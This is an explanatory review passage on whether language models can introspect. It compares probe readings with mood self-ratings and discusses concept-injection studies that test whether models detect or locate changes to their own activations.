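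Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking a model to rate its own state changes that state. The reading shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations between the first token of the rating and the first token of the next ordinary reply. Readings at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between the reading after the rating question and the reading at the next ordinary reply was only 0.12.

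A change of context could produce the same shift. When the model was asked how long the last response was, the readings also moved by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, on average in the same direction. That question is unrelated to feelings but, like the rating prompts, requires a single-digit answer. Readings at the first token of the rating varied only about a fifth as much as those at the start of an ordinary reply, which makes sense if the nearly identical wording of the rating prompts largely determines the readings. The shift is therefore weak evidence that asking a model about its mood changes its mood.

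The question comes after the response, so it can't change the response's activations. Attention could still retrieve those activations when the model produces its rating. Martorell and Bianchi tested whether it does in Llama 3B by steering along each probe's direction at only some of the tokens. The table shows how many points the rating changed between steering towards the low end of the state and towards the high end.

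| State | Steering throughout | Only before the question | Only from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question moved the probes' readings over the response by 9 to 16 times their usual standard deviation but barely changed the ratings, except for focus. So, at least in this model, ratings of wellbeing, interest and impulsivity hardly depend on what the probes read in the earlier response.

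The probe's readings may match the ratings more closely after the rating question simply because the probe partly reads the number the model is about to give. The model computes its rating from the same activation that the probe reads, which Martorell and Bianchi list as a limitation. When they instead compared the ratings with readings taken after the length question, β fell to between 0.01 and 0.07. This drop could occur because the probe reads the coming number or because the rating question produces a state of its own.

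A mismatch in time explains little. The question is about how the model feels "right now", while the earlier reading covers its last response. Asking instead how the model felt while writing that response raised β by at most 0.05, and β was still no higher than 0.11 for any state.

### Whether a rating measures the state it names

Steering throughout the conversation and the question moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations and the opposite way in two. The average effect was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. Martorell and Bianchi take this as evidence that the models use the steering directions to produce their ratings.

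Their control with random directions weakens that conclusion. In Llama 1B and 3B, they compared each of the eight effects with the effects of steering along 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 in only four of the eight cases. In Llama 1B, random directions could move a rating by almost four points, so a change in a rating under steering isn't necessarily caused by the state that the direction represents.

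A wellbeing rating should also follow the wellbeing probe more closely than the probes for other states. Ratings followed their own probe most closely in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected if the probes were assigned to states at random. In Llama 8B, the wellbeing rating had a β of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

Similarity between the four probes explained little of the variation in how closely a rating followed another state's probe. The correlation between two probes' readings explained only about 11% of it, and the similarity of their directions only 3%. The ratings of different states had an average correlation of 0.23, while the probe readings after the question were almost uncorrelated, at 0.02. This may be because the ratings share a general tendency towards high or low numbers, whatever the question.

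Ratings also depended little on whose state the question was about. The models' self-ratings had a standardised association of 0.31 to 0.44 with their ratings of "the assistant" in the same conversation, and 0.27 to 0.38 with their ratings of the user. Some overlap is reasonable, because a cheerful user may get a cheerful reply. But when the models rated focus, their self-ratings followed their ratings of the user more closely than their ratings of the assistant.

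Larger models did better on some of these measures. Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models' self-ratings were more distinct from their ratings of the user, and their ratings of different states were less correlated. But their self-ratings were not more strongly associated with the reading taken before the question, or more specific to their own probe.

The results don't show how well a much larger model such as Claude Mythos 5 can rate its own states. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each state, compressed every model to 4-bit precision, and didn't let the models reason before answering. But whatever the model's size, a correlation between its ratings and a probe is ambiguous if the probe is read only after the question, because the probe may be detecting the model's answer rather than its state.

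### Concept injection and four criteria for introspection

Researchers can know what a model should report about its internal state if they create that state themselves. Lindsey, at Anthropic, did this with concept injection in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025). Concept injection adds a vector for a concept, such as "ocean", to the model's activations while the model processes text that doesn't mention the concept. The researcher then asks whether the model notices anything unusual.

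In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compute their version of the vector from the activation at the last token of "Tell me about c", where c is the concept. They subtract the average over many English words and scale the result to length 1. They then multiply this vector by the length of the activation they are modifying and by a chosen strength, and add it to that activation.

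Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that when Lindsey injected a concept into a large model, the model sometimes reported that something unusual had happened and occasionally named the concept. In 100 runs without an injection, production models never claimed to notice one.

Lindsey proposed four criteria for calling a report introspective:

- **Accuracy:** the report describes the state correctly.
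- **Grounding:** the report depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state did.
- **Internality:** the state influences the report inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just translate the state directly into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Injecting "ocean" makes that word more likely in whatever the model writes next, including an answer about its own thoughts. The answer could then be accurate, grounded and internal even if the model had not detected anything unusual about its state. Ferrara calls this first-order leakage. The steering effects on mood ratings have the same problem, because adding a "happy" direction could raise the probability of high digits directly.

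Other researchers soon questioned what the reports show. Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general, which inflates its apparent success on yes-or-no questions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models' reports didn't reliably distinguish changes to their activations from manipulations of their input.

### Eight models that performed at chance

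Ferrara asked eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, whether someone had altered their computation while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. The main tests changed activations at layer 16. Further tests on three models also covered attention heads, dictionary features and other layers. The changes included zeroing or scaling part of the computation, so there was usually no concept for a model to name.

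Ferrara paired each altered run with a sham run, in which the model got the same question but nothing had changed. Let H be the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and F the share of sham runs in which it does. The sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion to the matching point on a standard normal curve. A model that gives the same answer every time has H = F and shows no sensitivity, however often it is right about the altered runs. This control was necessary. In the eight-model test, Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs, while Qwen2.5-7B never reported one in either.

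Across 508 pairs from all eight models, d′ was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.04. A larger test of 11,216 pairs gave an AUROC of 0.5007, and Ferrara calculates that the true value is below 0.5015. This tight bound comes from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and excludes runs in which either answer was unreadable. When Ferrara counted unreadable answers as reports of no change, d′ fell from 0.004 to −0.122, so the sign of such small estimates is uninformative.

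Linear probes could detect the same changes. At layer 16, they distinguished altered from unaltered activations with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B, on 48 held-out activations for each model. Probes at later layers made no errors on samples of that size. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report changes. Tested with directions it had not seen in training, the copy was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs.

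Ferrara concludes that the information is in the activations but is lost before the model gives its report. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. The probes were trained on 144 labelled activations and the fine-tuned model on 800 examples, while the original models had no training for the task. As with number comparison, this training may have created an ability instead of revealing one. The fine-tuned model was also tested only on the kind of change it had been trained to report, in which random directions replaced the activations at the first three tokens. Its success shows that the test can register a correct report, but not that the original models had a hidden ability to give one.

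Qwen2.5-7B always said that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence in that answer was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered runs. The confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. The model may have had some access to the change, but disturbing its activations could also have lowered its confidence directly. Other models' answers seemed to respond to disturbance in general. For example, Phi-4 reported a change in 58% of runs with a random perturbation but only 30% of runs with the targeted one.

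### Three models that could locate an injected concept

Zou and colleagues gave models prompts that each contained ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of these tokens or at none, and asked the model where the change had occurred. The model had to answer with a label or "none". They compared the logits of only these eleven answers at the first output token, so the model could not get clues from text it had already written. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the tokens.

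| Model | Correct position, with an injection | Correct "none", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Two controls suggest that the models were responding specifically to the injected concepts. The models gave few correct answers when the concept's word replaced the token and nothing was injected. Their accuracy was below chance when the injected directions were random but of the same length.

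However, Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately in preliminary tests. They evaluated the models on 100 of these concepts with new tokens. The figures therefore measure what the models can do under favourable conditions, not how often they would detect an arbitrary change. False reports also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of runs without an injection.

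They then looked for the components that produce these answers. An attention module consists of several heads, each of which draws information from selected tokens. In the middle layers of each model, they found 32 "gate heads", about 3% to 4% of all the model's heads, that affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports.

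To test these roles, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from other runs. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even when the router heads' outputs came from a run with one. In another test, the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at a different position. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of runs and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

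The gate heads find relevant tokens by comparing a query vector with a key vector at each token. The researchers compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located poorly. The main change that the injection made to the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the well-located concepts, but its component along the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times larger. This suggests that the change's alignment with the query mattered more than its size. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not vary the alignment to test whether accuracy would change too.

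These results meet the first three criteria reasonably well. The answers are often accurate, they depend on the injected state, and the model can't have inferred them from its own text. The model is also unlikely to be translating the injected vector directly into words, because a vector for "ocean" has no obvious way of making the label "6" more probable.

Whether the models meet the fourth criterion depends on what counts as a metacognitive representation. The heads might find a token that doesn't fit its surroundings and pass on that token's label, without representing that anyone changed the model's state. Singh and colleagues would call this anomaly detection, and want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's own states. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspective access if the report is grounded and internal and doesn't directly translate the change into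 an answer.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Ferrara's test, the model's reports had an AUROC of 0.482, slightly below chance, though on only 56 pairs. In the test by Zou and colleagues, the model named the right position 44% of the time.

One difference is that a concept vector resembles something the model represents when it processes normal text, whereas zeroing or scaling an activation usually doesn't correspond to any particular concept. Zou and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, because the models couldn't locate random directions that were as large as the concept vectors.

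The questions also differ in difficulty. With ten candidates, the model can compare the altered token with nine unaltered ones in the same prompt. A model asked whether its computation has changed has no such reference, and may have a default answer to the question. Ferrara also asked three of the models where the change was, but the answer had to be a layer number, and layers, unlike token positions, aren't visible in a prompt. In 967 of 1,184 altered runs, the models responded that they couldn't name a layer.

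Scoring may also account for some of the gap. Comparing the logits of eleven allowed answers always gives a result and can detect small shifts in probability. Ferrara instead scored answers that the models wrote in a fixed format. Between 29% and 53% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were unreadable, depending on the condition, and a model may keep writing "no" even as the probability of "yes" rises. Finally, Zou and colleagues tuned the injection and selected the concepts for accuracy, while Ferrara did not choose changes based on how well the models could report them.

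Researchers could separate these explanations by combining the two designs. They could inject the concepts that the models located well and ask Ferrara's yes-or-no question, then zero or scale the activation at one of the ten tokens and ask for its position. If the models succeeded only with injected concepts, whichever question they were asked, the kind of change would be the main cause. The main cause would be the question if they succeeded only when choosing among positions.

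Neither result does much to show whether ratings of mood are valid. A model might locate a strong injected concept but be unable to report a weaker state that arises in ordinary conversation, such as the wellbeing and interest that Martorell and Bianchi studied. It might also fail to notice a zeroed activation and still have access to more natural states.

### Which representations a model can put into words

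A model may be able to report only some of what its activations contain. Zou and colleagues cite *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) for its account of which representations a model can verbalise. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available to many other processes at once, including speech.

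If language models have something similar, a probe could accurately read a quantity that lies outside the workspace and that the model could therefore never describe. This could also explain why the two studies disagree. A vector taken from the point where a model is about to talk about a concept is likely to lie in the verbalisable part, while the effect of zeroing an activation may not. Neither study tested this. A test could measure how much of each injected vector lies in the verbalisable part and check whether that predicts which concepts the models can locate.
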